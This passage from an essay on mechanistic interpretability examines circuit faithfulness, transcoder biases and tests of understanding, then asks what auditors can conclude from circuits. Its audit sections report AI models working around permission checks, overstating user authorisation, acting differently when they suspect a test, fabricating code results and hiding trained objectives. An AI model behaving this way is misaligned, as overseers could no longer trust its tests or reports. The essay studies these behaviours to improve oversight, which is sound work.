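Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total signal of 4, and that the overall size of the activations is 10. Dividing the signal by that size gives 0.4. If only two of the nodes are kept, the signal before division falls to 0.4, but if the overall size also falls to 1, the final signal is still 0.4. The two nodes seem to produce the whole effect, although they supplied only a tenth of the signal in the full model.

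Drori confirmed that the activations were smaller in the pruned models, so the last normalisation enlarged them more. To prevent this, Drori ran the original model on the same text, saved its normalisation divisors and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes would then produce a signal of 0.04. With the divisors frozen, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

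Freezing did not reliably produce better circuits, though. Circuits found with freezing did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Drori had expected an improvement in both and still thinks freezing is right in principle. The comparison may also depend on luck, because Drori chose the pruning settings once for each model and task, then reused them in all 100 runs.

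Gao and colleagues also rescale the circuit's final scores after pruning, adjusting their scale and offset to reduce the loss. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### Removing other parts at random

A researcher who works on decomposing weights replied to Drori, reporting similar problems and suggesting a change to the ablations. If we can ablate any set of a network's many nodes, we can choose nodes whose effects cancel exactly as needed to produce the answer we want.

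In a simple example, the full model's score for the right answer is 2. Node K contributes 2, A contributes 5 and B contributes −5. We want to know whether K alone is an adequate circuit.

| Nodes left in | Score |
|---|---|
| K, A and B | 2 |
| K | 2 |
| K and A | 7 |
| K and B | −3 |

The usual test compares only the first two rows, whose outputs match perfectly. But if A and B were really irrelevant, removing just one of them wouldn't change the output either, and the last two rows show that it does. A suggested alternative is to keep the proposed circuit and repeatedly ablate random selections of everything else. A faithful circuit should give roughly the same output each time.

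Random ablation should be much harder for a nonsense circuit to pass. If the circuit works only because certain opposing nodes are missing, the wrong answer should return when some of them are present. Random ablation also makes the normalisation trick less useful, since the circuit has to work while other nodes still add to the size of the activations.

A random sample may still miss the few selections that break the circuit, so an adversarial test uses gradient descent to search for the worst one. The same researcher warns that this search needs limits, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting small amounts of noise on each input. One limit is to require a single selection for a whole batch of inputs.

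### The pruning method or the sparse model?

Drori criticizes the pruning method, not the training of models with sparse weights. A sparse model could have simple circuits even if this method often returns the wrong ones. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

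The replication also ablated nodes differently from the original. Drori set them to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though even matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes. So the failures don't show that the string and bracket circuits are wrong. The bracket circuit has particularly good support, because it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model. But nobody has studied the other 17 tasks by hand in comparable detail, and the average size of their circuits is part of the evidence for the sixteenfold difference.

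Drori also checked how many of the model's 20 most important nodes appeared in each circuit. All the circuits did badly. However, many of the missing nodes were active on almost everything and may only have kept the activations in their normal range, so Drori didn't treat the result as decisive.

### When two steps become one

A transcoder can also produce a misleading circuit, even though nobody prunes the original model to make it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies the kind of transcoder used for the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature can write to its own layer and to every later one. The researchers built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes

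(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

The first layer has four neurons, one each for "a but not b", "b but not a", "c but not d" and "d but not c". If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1, and if c and d differ, one of the last two does. The second layer has one neuron, which adds all four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but it replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, such as a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0, and wrote the answer directly. It used no features in the second layer.

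If we set the output of the "a but not b" neuron to 0 on the input 1, 0, 1, 0, the second-layer neuron receives a total of 1, subtracts 1 and outputs 0. But in the transcoder's circuit, the answer stays at 1 because it comes straight from the inputs. Someone who read that circuit would think the intermediate XORs had no effect on the answer. A transcoder with separate features for each layer recovered both steps.

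The penalty used in training helps to explain this. It discourages active features, but it increases little when an active feature writes to more layers. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of a single vector containing everything the feature writes. If a feature writes equally strongly to nine layers, its vector is √9 = 3 times as long as if it wrote to only one. Using nine separate features, one for each layer, would make the penalty nine times as large.

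A lookup table is unusually easy to use when a network has only four bits of input, so the researchers also looked for signs of the problem in language models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

They then compared graphs of how Gemma 2, a small model from Google, completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the model appeared to have just memorised the text. The single-layer graph also showed features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 others. Suppressing those features made the model write "selling" instead. This suggests the cross-layer graph left out a real step, but the researchers can't be sure which graph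 is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the model's full computation.

This bias removes steps, so it doesn't undermine the evidence that Haiku uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. Interventions on Haiku itself also support the Texas step. But the bias raises doubts about the direct connections from Dallas to Austin in the same graph. They may be a real shortcut, or the transcoder may have created some of them by skipping a step.

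### Taking apart the original weights

Some researchers try to avoid both sparse training and the separate features of a transcoder by decomposing the weights of an existing model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, with a set of intermediate units between them. Non-zero weights in A connect each unit to a few inputs, and non-zero weights in B connect it to a few outputs, so researchers can treat the unit as a node and prune it as usual.

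When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same task performance. They found the same pattern in Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 200 times larger, though again they replaced only one matrix. Exact factorisations into dense matrices didn't give such small circuits, so the sparse connections seem to matter.

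Replacing all 48 attention and perceptron matrices in GPT-2 was harder, because small errors built up from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues retrained the non-zero weights, which lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start had about the same loss (3.45) but used 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with about 21 million for their method. But the weights were retrained to make good predictions, and they may do so in a different way from the original model. Yan and colleagues also test their circuits by setting everything else to its average or to zero, so Drori's objections could apply here too.

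Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build random and adversarial ablation into the decomposition. They split each weight matrix into a sum of pieces that each read one direction in the activations and write one direction, plus a correction for anything left over, so the total exactly equals the original matrix. Since each piece belongs to one matrix, it can't write its output directly to a layer several layers later, as a cross-layer feature can.

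For each token, a separate network predicts the importance of every piece on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1. Training penalises any change in the model's output, both when the factors are random and when an adversary chooses them to change the output as much as possible. Two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important, because removing only one would change the output.

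Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces. On average, 205 of these were important for each token. The table gives the model's loss on new text without the leftover correction.

| Pieces left in | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Less important pieces scaled at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
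| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the gap between 2.94 and 2.71 is larger than it may sound. Removing all the unimportant pieces also did more harm than scaling them at random, which leaves about half of their strength in place. So the unimportant pieces together contribute something that a circuit of important pieces leaves out.

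The adversarial results depend heavily on how long the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the original and ablated models' predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160, by which point the decomposition had clearly failed. They don't think a good decomposition should survive every possible attack, so anyone using this test must also decide how strong the adversary should be.

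## How can anyone tell whether a circuit has been understood?

Ablation and pruning tests compare a circuit with the model it came from, so they don't test what a person has learned from reading the circuit. Computer chips are a useful comparison because engineers already know how they work, so we can check an investigator's conclusions.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record the state of every one at every moment. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours to study.

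They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors perform simple functions, such as adding bits, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher might conclude from the results that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

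Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. When the researchers reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real, but the researchers learned little from them about how the chip processes information.

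An engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an adder and saving the result. The adder consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. At each level, the engineer can say how the outputs depend on the inputs without referring to the levels below.

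The simulation also shows why correct predictions aren't always a sign of understanding. It predicts everything the chip will do, but only by executing every step.

Jonas and Kording tested methods, so their results don't show what a patient newcomer could learn by reading the wiring diagram. They also simulated only the start of each game. They think they would have learned more by removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Interpretability researchers usually study one narrow task at a time, which may avoid some of the problem.

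### Four things to ask of an explanation

Someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to do more than describe it. We could ask for any of the following:

| Task | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict outputs on new inputs | A wrong rule that happened to fit the old inputs | A different algorithm with the same outputs |
| Predict the effect of an edit | A missing backup, or a step assigned to the wrong component | Errors about parts that nobody edits |
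| Build a working version by hand | A gap in the proposed method | A trained network that uses another method |
| Derive the accuracy from the weights | Unexplained parts that affect the accuracy | A lack of insight, if the derivation checks every case |

Suppose someone claims that a network finds the majority of three bits with the XOR circuit, when it actually counts them. They will predict every output correctly and can build a working circuit. But they will fail to predict the effect of an edit to "a is outvoted", because the network has no internal value that represents it. They also can't use their account to derive the network's accuracy from its weights.

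Edits to a model's activations can be strong evidence that a circuit has been understood when the predicted effect is specific. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) studies how a small transformer combines familiar parts in new ways. The researchers described the circuit's operation like a short program and used that description to choose precise edits to the activations, which changed the model's behaviour predictably.

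The effects of some edits are easier to predict. *Sparse Transformer* describes an 11-neuron circuit that predicts a verb about eating when a hungry character looks for something to do. Multiplying the hunger neuron's activation by −5 sharply reduced the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate", and raised those of "spin", "point" and "wonder". Anyone who had seen only the label "hunger" could have predicted the drop, but predicting which words would become more likely would have been much more impressive.

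A separate hand-built network shows only that a method works, not that the original network uses it. Putting the hand-built part into the original network, where it has to work with everything around it, can fix this. Jonas and Kording discuss a similar idea for brains, that we understand a region when we can replace it with a synthetic component. Nanda and colleagues did something like this when they replaced most of the neurons in their modular addition network with formulas.

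### What people do with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that users' behaviour, not model builders' intuitions, should determine what counts as interpretable. In its four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

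The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so the conditions differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the least accurate, and seeing the weights seemed to make their guesses worse. People also did not follow the simple, visible model more closely than the larger, hidden one, although on average they would have estimated prices better by copying it.

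The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for how many a one-bedroom apartment needs, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

That result depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, the effect returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the model distracted people from the apartment.

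So being able to predict a model doesn't guarantee that someone will notice when it is wrong. These participants were not specialists, though, and a linear model is much simpler than most circuits. The researchers themselves could see from the visible weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartment to exploit this.

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which people read a circuit from a neural network and then had to predict its behaviour or notice its mistakes, though such experiments may exist. Without them, the claim that a circuit is easy to understand depends mostly on the judgement of the researchers who found it, who have usually spent far longer studying it than any other reader will.

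### Forty bits of surprise

ARC's stricter test for its AlgZoo networks, *surprise accounting*, is used to judge whether an estimate of a network's accuracy from its weights is a full explanation. The test doesn't involve readers.

Surprise is measured in bits. A check's success counts as one bit if it had one chance in two of succeeding, and as n bits if it had one chance in 2^n. The total includes the surprise of every surprising fact in the explanation, plus any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation.

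A Game of Life circuit must give the right answer for each of 512 neighbourhoods. If we have no explanation and treat each answer as a coin toss, getting them all right is 512 bits of surprise. Checking the neighbourhoods one by one doesn't reduce the surprise, because the explanation then contains 512 surprising facts. A better explanation would derive many of the answers from a few facts about the circuit.

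ARC's smallest example is the network with two neurons and 10 parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers. Its explanation has these steps:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons so that the input weights are +1 and −1, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
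| Deduce that the possible inputs fall into six regions, with a simple formula in each | 0 |
| In four regions, check which of the two inputs has the larger weight | 4 |
| In the other two, check that the weights match to about one part in 2^11, or 2,048 | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The near-matches in the last two regions add 11 bits of surprise each. They also account for the network's error rate of one in 13,000. The mismatch rotates the boundary between the two answers by a total of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, which leaves almost no surprise. The estimate takes only a handful of operations, whereas random testing would need tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

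ARC decides whether 40 bits is good enough by comparing it with how strongly training selected the network. If training picked out one network in 2^40, we should expect about 40 bits of coincidence in the result. An explanation that needs many more bits than that has left some regularity unexplained. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible here, because training probably had to make the weights in the last two regions almost equal. But ARC judged this rather than measuring it, so the claim of full understanding is a little uncertain even for a network with 10 parameters.

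The explanation also comes close to checking every case, which works only because there are six. In deeper networks, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The selection can't exceed the number of bits in the weights, since training changes nothing else in the network. In AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, that limit is 13,824 bits if each weight is a 32-bit number. Its 16 neurons update ten times, which allows up to 2^160 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most of these may be impossible, but if even 20,000 occur and each adds one bit, the explanation already exceeds that limit. A computer might finish the list, but it would contain more coincidences than training could have produced, so some of them must have a shorter explanation.

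Large models are much further from passing this test. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by the centre's executive director, points out that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem but cannot derive that rate from how the model works. The director thinks an explanation of the rate very likely exists in principle, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations will be practical, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

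### Why shorter proofs need more insight

A derivation can also take the form of a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no multi-layer perceptrons. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time.

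The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For example, if the largest number is 50, the next is 49, and the other two are much smaller, 50 receives about 77% of the attention and 49 receives almost all the rest.

The researchers then used this explanation to prove that each network's accuracy was at least a certain level. They tried 102 kinds of proof, including these:

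| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sets of up to three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without a trick for combining them | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Running the network on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. The second proof takes about four million times less computation. It uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average, so two different wrong numbers can't distort the output more than one of them would if it filled both positions. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number (because the network gives its answer at that position) and one other.

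Checking pairs requires more knowledge of the network, such as the fact that the last number has little effect on which numbers receive attention. Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the values it took directly from the network. The count fell from about 2^30 for the first proof to 2^14 for the second and 2^13 for the third. The shorter proofs also gave weaker bounds, because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

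*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of this kind for accuracy and simplicity. Researchers have used them to compare rival accounts of networks trained on group operations. But a low bound doesn't always mean the explanation is bad, since the proof may be clumsy. The trick in the table doubled the bound by reducing the error that arises when a proof minimises two parts of a calculation separately and so gives the same number a different value in each. Finding the trick took some mathematical skill as well as knowledge of which parts of the network hardly vary.

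A more serious problem is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 independent errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. They mostly cancel, so their total is usually around 0.1. But a proof that can't show why they cancel must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never fail, but the proof can't guarantee the right answer for any input.

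Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified the calculation of attention, which multiplies several matrices. Simplifying the final product caused only a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made it useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. One response, which ARC now takes, is to estimate what typically happens instead of proving what must happen.

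### Descriptions written by machines

Explaining a large model by hand would take too long, so researchers have started using language models for parts of the job. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features, which Anthropic's researchers did themselves for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *ADAG* also groups the features automatically. It reproduced an earlier study of how a model names state capitals, and found groups of features that lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice in response to a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards.

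Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied a similar idea to single weights:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at each token.
2. Show a language model the passages that account for 90% of the change. Ask it for a short rule, written as computer code, that identifies where the weight matters. Collect 100 candidate rules.
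3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then restore it only where the rule doesn't apply.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.340 to 2.350. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, which undoes 90% of the damage. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.349, which undoes 10%. The score is the smaller of the first share and 1 minus the second, in this case 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A rule that applied to a random 40% of tokens would score only about 0.4, because restoring the weight on those tokens would undo about 40% of the damage and restoring it on the rest would undo about 60%.

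In the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, the rule for one weight was that the token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight on those words recovered all the lost performance, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none.

The table shows the share of non-zero weights whose rule passed a test on new text. The stricter test used ten separate text samples, and a rule passed only if its average score was high enough and reliably better than chance.

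| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. Another version of the abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, which matches the easier test. Sparse models did clearly better than dense ones on both tests.

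The order of the four models is more reliable than the exact percentages. When the researchers used a different language model to write the rules, the percentages changed by up to about 30 points, but the order stayed the same. A weight can also fail because the rules are too limited. For example, one weight helps the sparse Python model avoid closing a string too early. The best rule about the current token alone scored −0.98 for this weight, but a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

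### Does a person need to understand the description?

Each of these rules gives a reader some understanding. Someone who knows the rule about "import" and "from" can predict where removing the weight will do damage, but not which next words the weight makes more likely, because, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, the rule describes when a weight matters and not what it computes.

The rules are most informative when a reader can combine them. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect digits, and the rules for its nine non-zero input weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Another neuron, in the sparse story model, responds to verbs of speech. Some of its weights increase its activation on "said" and "whispered", while others, which the label "speech verbs" does not cover, reduce it on "thought" and "believed".

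A reader can take in nine rules together, but a sparse transformer has tens of thousands of non-zero weights. Even after reading a rule for each weight, the reader would still need to work out how the weights produce any particular behaviour. The list of rules would resemble the complete wiring diagram of the microprocessor with a short note beside every transistor.

For some purposes, we can rely on an explanation without understanding it. For example, a computer can check a proof that a network finds the largest number at least 95% of the time. ARC hopes to find explanations with an algorithm, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". People would still have to decide what to prove. This is simple for finding the largest of four numbers, because everyone agrees on the right answer, but much harder for medical advice.

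But if the aim is for a person to understand the circuit, a test on new text isn't enough. In an experiment like the one with apartment prices, researchers could give the rules to some readers but not others, then ask both groups to predict the effects of new edits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their rules on new text but report no test with human readers.

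## What may an overseer conclude from a circuit?

An overseer reads a circuit to decide, for example, whether to release a model or how much to let it do without supervision. The circuit often comes from a single prompt or a narrow task, but the decision applies to everything people will later ask the model to do. Whether the circuit supports the decision depends on exactly what the overseer claims it shows.

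### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| This component took part in this answer | Changing the component in the original model changes the answer, and similar changes elsewhere don't | The change disrupted the model in general |
| The model reached this answer by this route | Edits to each step have the predicted effects on later steps and on the answer | A parallel route, or a step that exists only in the pruned or replacement model |
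| The model will do the same on other inputs | Correct predictions on new inputs, including some on which rival explanations disagree | Another rule that gives the same answers on every tested input |
| The model contains no mechanism for a given harmful behaviour | An account of the whole model that covers every input it could receive | One unexplained part, or one trigger that nobody tried |

It is easier to show that a component took part than to show that it didn't, because self-repair can hide the effect of removing it.

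The tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas allow an overseer to conclude that the model used the Texas step. The overseer can't conclude that it used only that step, because the graph also contained a possible shortcut.

An overseer can sometimes predict what a model will do on other inputs without knowing how it computes its answers. Tests on thousands of sums, for example, are probably better evidence that a model can add than any circuit. A circuit is most useful for inputs that the tests left out, as when Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. But a circuit can also mislead on those inputs, since many of Drori's pruned circuits followed a rule that the full model didn't.

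The claim that a mechanism is absent is much stronger than the other three because it covers the whole model. A circuit covers only part of the computation, so an overseer who has found a hundred harmless circuits may still have missed a harmful one. An attribution graph could miss a harmful circuit that lies in the error nodes, in the frozen attention patterns or in features that are inactive on the prompt being studied.

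### An agent and a permission check

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a coding agent will respect a permission check when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks during internal use, and in some cases overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic saw this and similar behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

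In a hypothetical audit, the agent stops at the check and asks for permission in 98 of 100 test runs. An attribution graph for one run shows features labelled "this is a test" activating features labelled "ask permission". When the auditor suppresses the test features, the agent stops in only 70 runs. When the auditor suppresses other features equally strongly, the agent stops in 97. If the agent still writes code normally with the test features suppressed, this is good evidence that those features contributed to some of its decisions to stop.

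The auditor can't yet conclude that the agent stops because it recognises a test. The agent still stopped in 70 runs with the test features suppressed, so there is probably another route to stopping. To check the route in the graph, the auditor could suppress only the "ask permission" features and see whether the agent goes ahead while the test features remain active. The auditor could also activate the test features in runs where the agent ignored the check, and see whether it then asks for permission.

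To predict what the agent will do in real use, the auditor has to determine whether its rule is "stop at every permission check" or "stop at permission checks in tests". Both rules fit the ordinary test runs, so the auditor needs runs that the agent doesn't take for tests, such as replays of real work with the outside connections disabled. Such runs may be getting harder to create. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Suppressing the test features might replace realistic runs, but the evidence would be indirect because nobody will deploy the model in that state.

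Showing that the agent has no mechanism for bypassing checks is harder still. If it bypasses a check once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 test runs will show no bypass. After n runs without a bypass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a bypass, and those runs have to resemble real use. The circuit doesn't help much because it describes one way the agent stops, not the ways it might bypass a check.

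Even so, the audit is useful. Recognising tests apparently contributes to the agent's good behaviour, so the agent will probably stop less than 98% of the time in real use. That is a good reason to enforce the permission check in software that the agent can't change.

### Probes and features in audits

Most of the internal evidence in published audits comes from simpler tools than circuits. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers can also monitor or suppress a single feature. They can use either tool without knowing how the model gets from its input to its output. But a probe may detect information the model never uses, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

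In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. To create the objective, they gave the model invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such error was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and failed to find it.

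The successful teams used behavioural tests, searches of the training data and features that sparse autoencoders had learned from the model's activations. They didn't need a circuit. It is unclear how much the features helped, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool in which one language model turns an activation into a description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. On a benchmark that uses an intentionally misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without that model's training data. This is stronger evidence that looking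 inside a model is useful, although in both studies the researchers knew there was something to find.

The descriptions are easy to read, but they don't show how the model gets from input to output. Training also doesn't reward a description for being true, so an invented detail may remain if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

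### The system cards of 2026

Developers publish system cards to report how they tested a model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. It describes them as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The audit therefore used circuits directly, but for a much more modest purpose than showing that the model is safe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their tool in the Opus 4.6 audit, and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

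*White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic used single features to search a large number of the model's training transcripts. An automated system flagged transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. For example, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A feature can be useful for this even if its label is only roughly right, because people then read the flagged transcripts. The same imprecision would do more damage in a circuit, where later steps of the explanation depend on the label.

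Anthropic also suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and the model became more deceptive. The company called the result moderately concerning but released the model. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its internal analyses indicated the model was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive as it took them.

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator, based on Claude, that read transcripts alongside descriptions of the model's activations and looked for mismatches. In one transcript, the model could not run code but claimed that its second version of a game's computer opponent "wins decisively" in its own runs. The descriptions at those words indicated that the model represented the runs as invented. In another, the model spent months of simulated time supporting a user who had become dependent on it. The descriptions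 referred to a graded exercise, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading.

Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. However, the investigator mostly examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, so the method had little chance of finding problems that didn't show in behaviour. All the activations also came from an early version of the model. A reader of the game transcript could already tell the results were false, since the model couldn't run code. The internal evidence showed that the falsehood was probably not an innocent mistake.

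### Did any of this change a decision?

Probes have the clearest record of practical use. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its probe research had informed misuse detectors it deployed in Gemini. These detectors flag harmful requests from users, not hidden aims in the model.

In its September 2026 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of anything it had found inside the model. In these accounts, no company says that a circuit changed a decision about release, although companies may not publish all their reasons. Circuits and features may also affect decisions less visibly, by helping developers fix a problem during training.

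Claims of absence also rest on other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the nature of the training Anthropic actually used, and its alignment assessment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The grounds aren't fully independent, because a model that recognises tests could mislead both the current assessment and those of earlier models.

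For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. This caution seems right, since tests are likely to miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the card for the next release, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the new model's greater capabilities weakened some of these arguments, but kept its conclusions because it thought they had more support than they needed. thezvi broadly accepts this but worries about judging each model by how it differs from the last one. Each change may look small enough to dismiss, even if the changes together make the original argument unconvincing.

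### A network that hides its trigger

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network with all of its weights and challenged people to work out what it does. The network outputs 0 for almost every text, so in practice solvers had to find a text that produces something else. The puzzle is a simple version of the auditor's hardest problem, a model that behaves the same way on every test but differently on one secret input.

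Alex, a university student, solved it. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have designed the network by hand. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored values. For a number v and a stored value x, they compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

If x is 200 and v is also 200, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is 203, it is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and if v is 198, all three terms are 0. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if every number matches.

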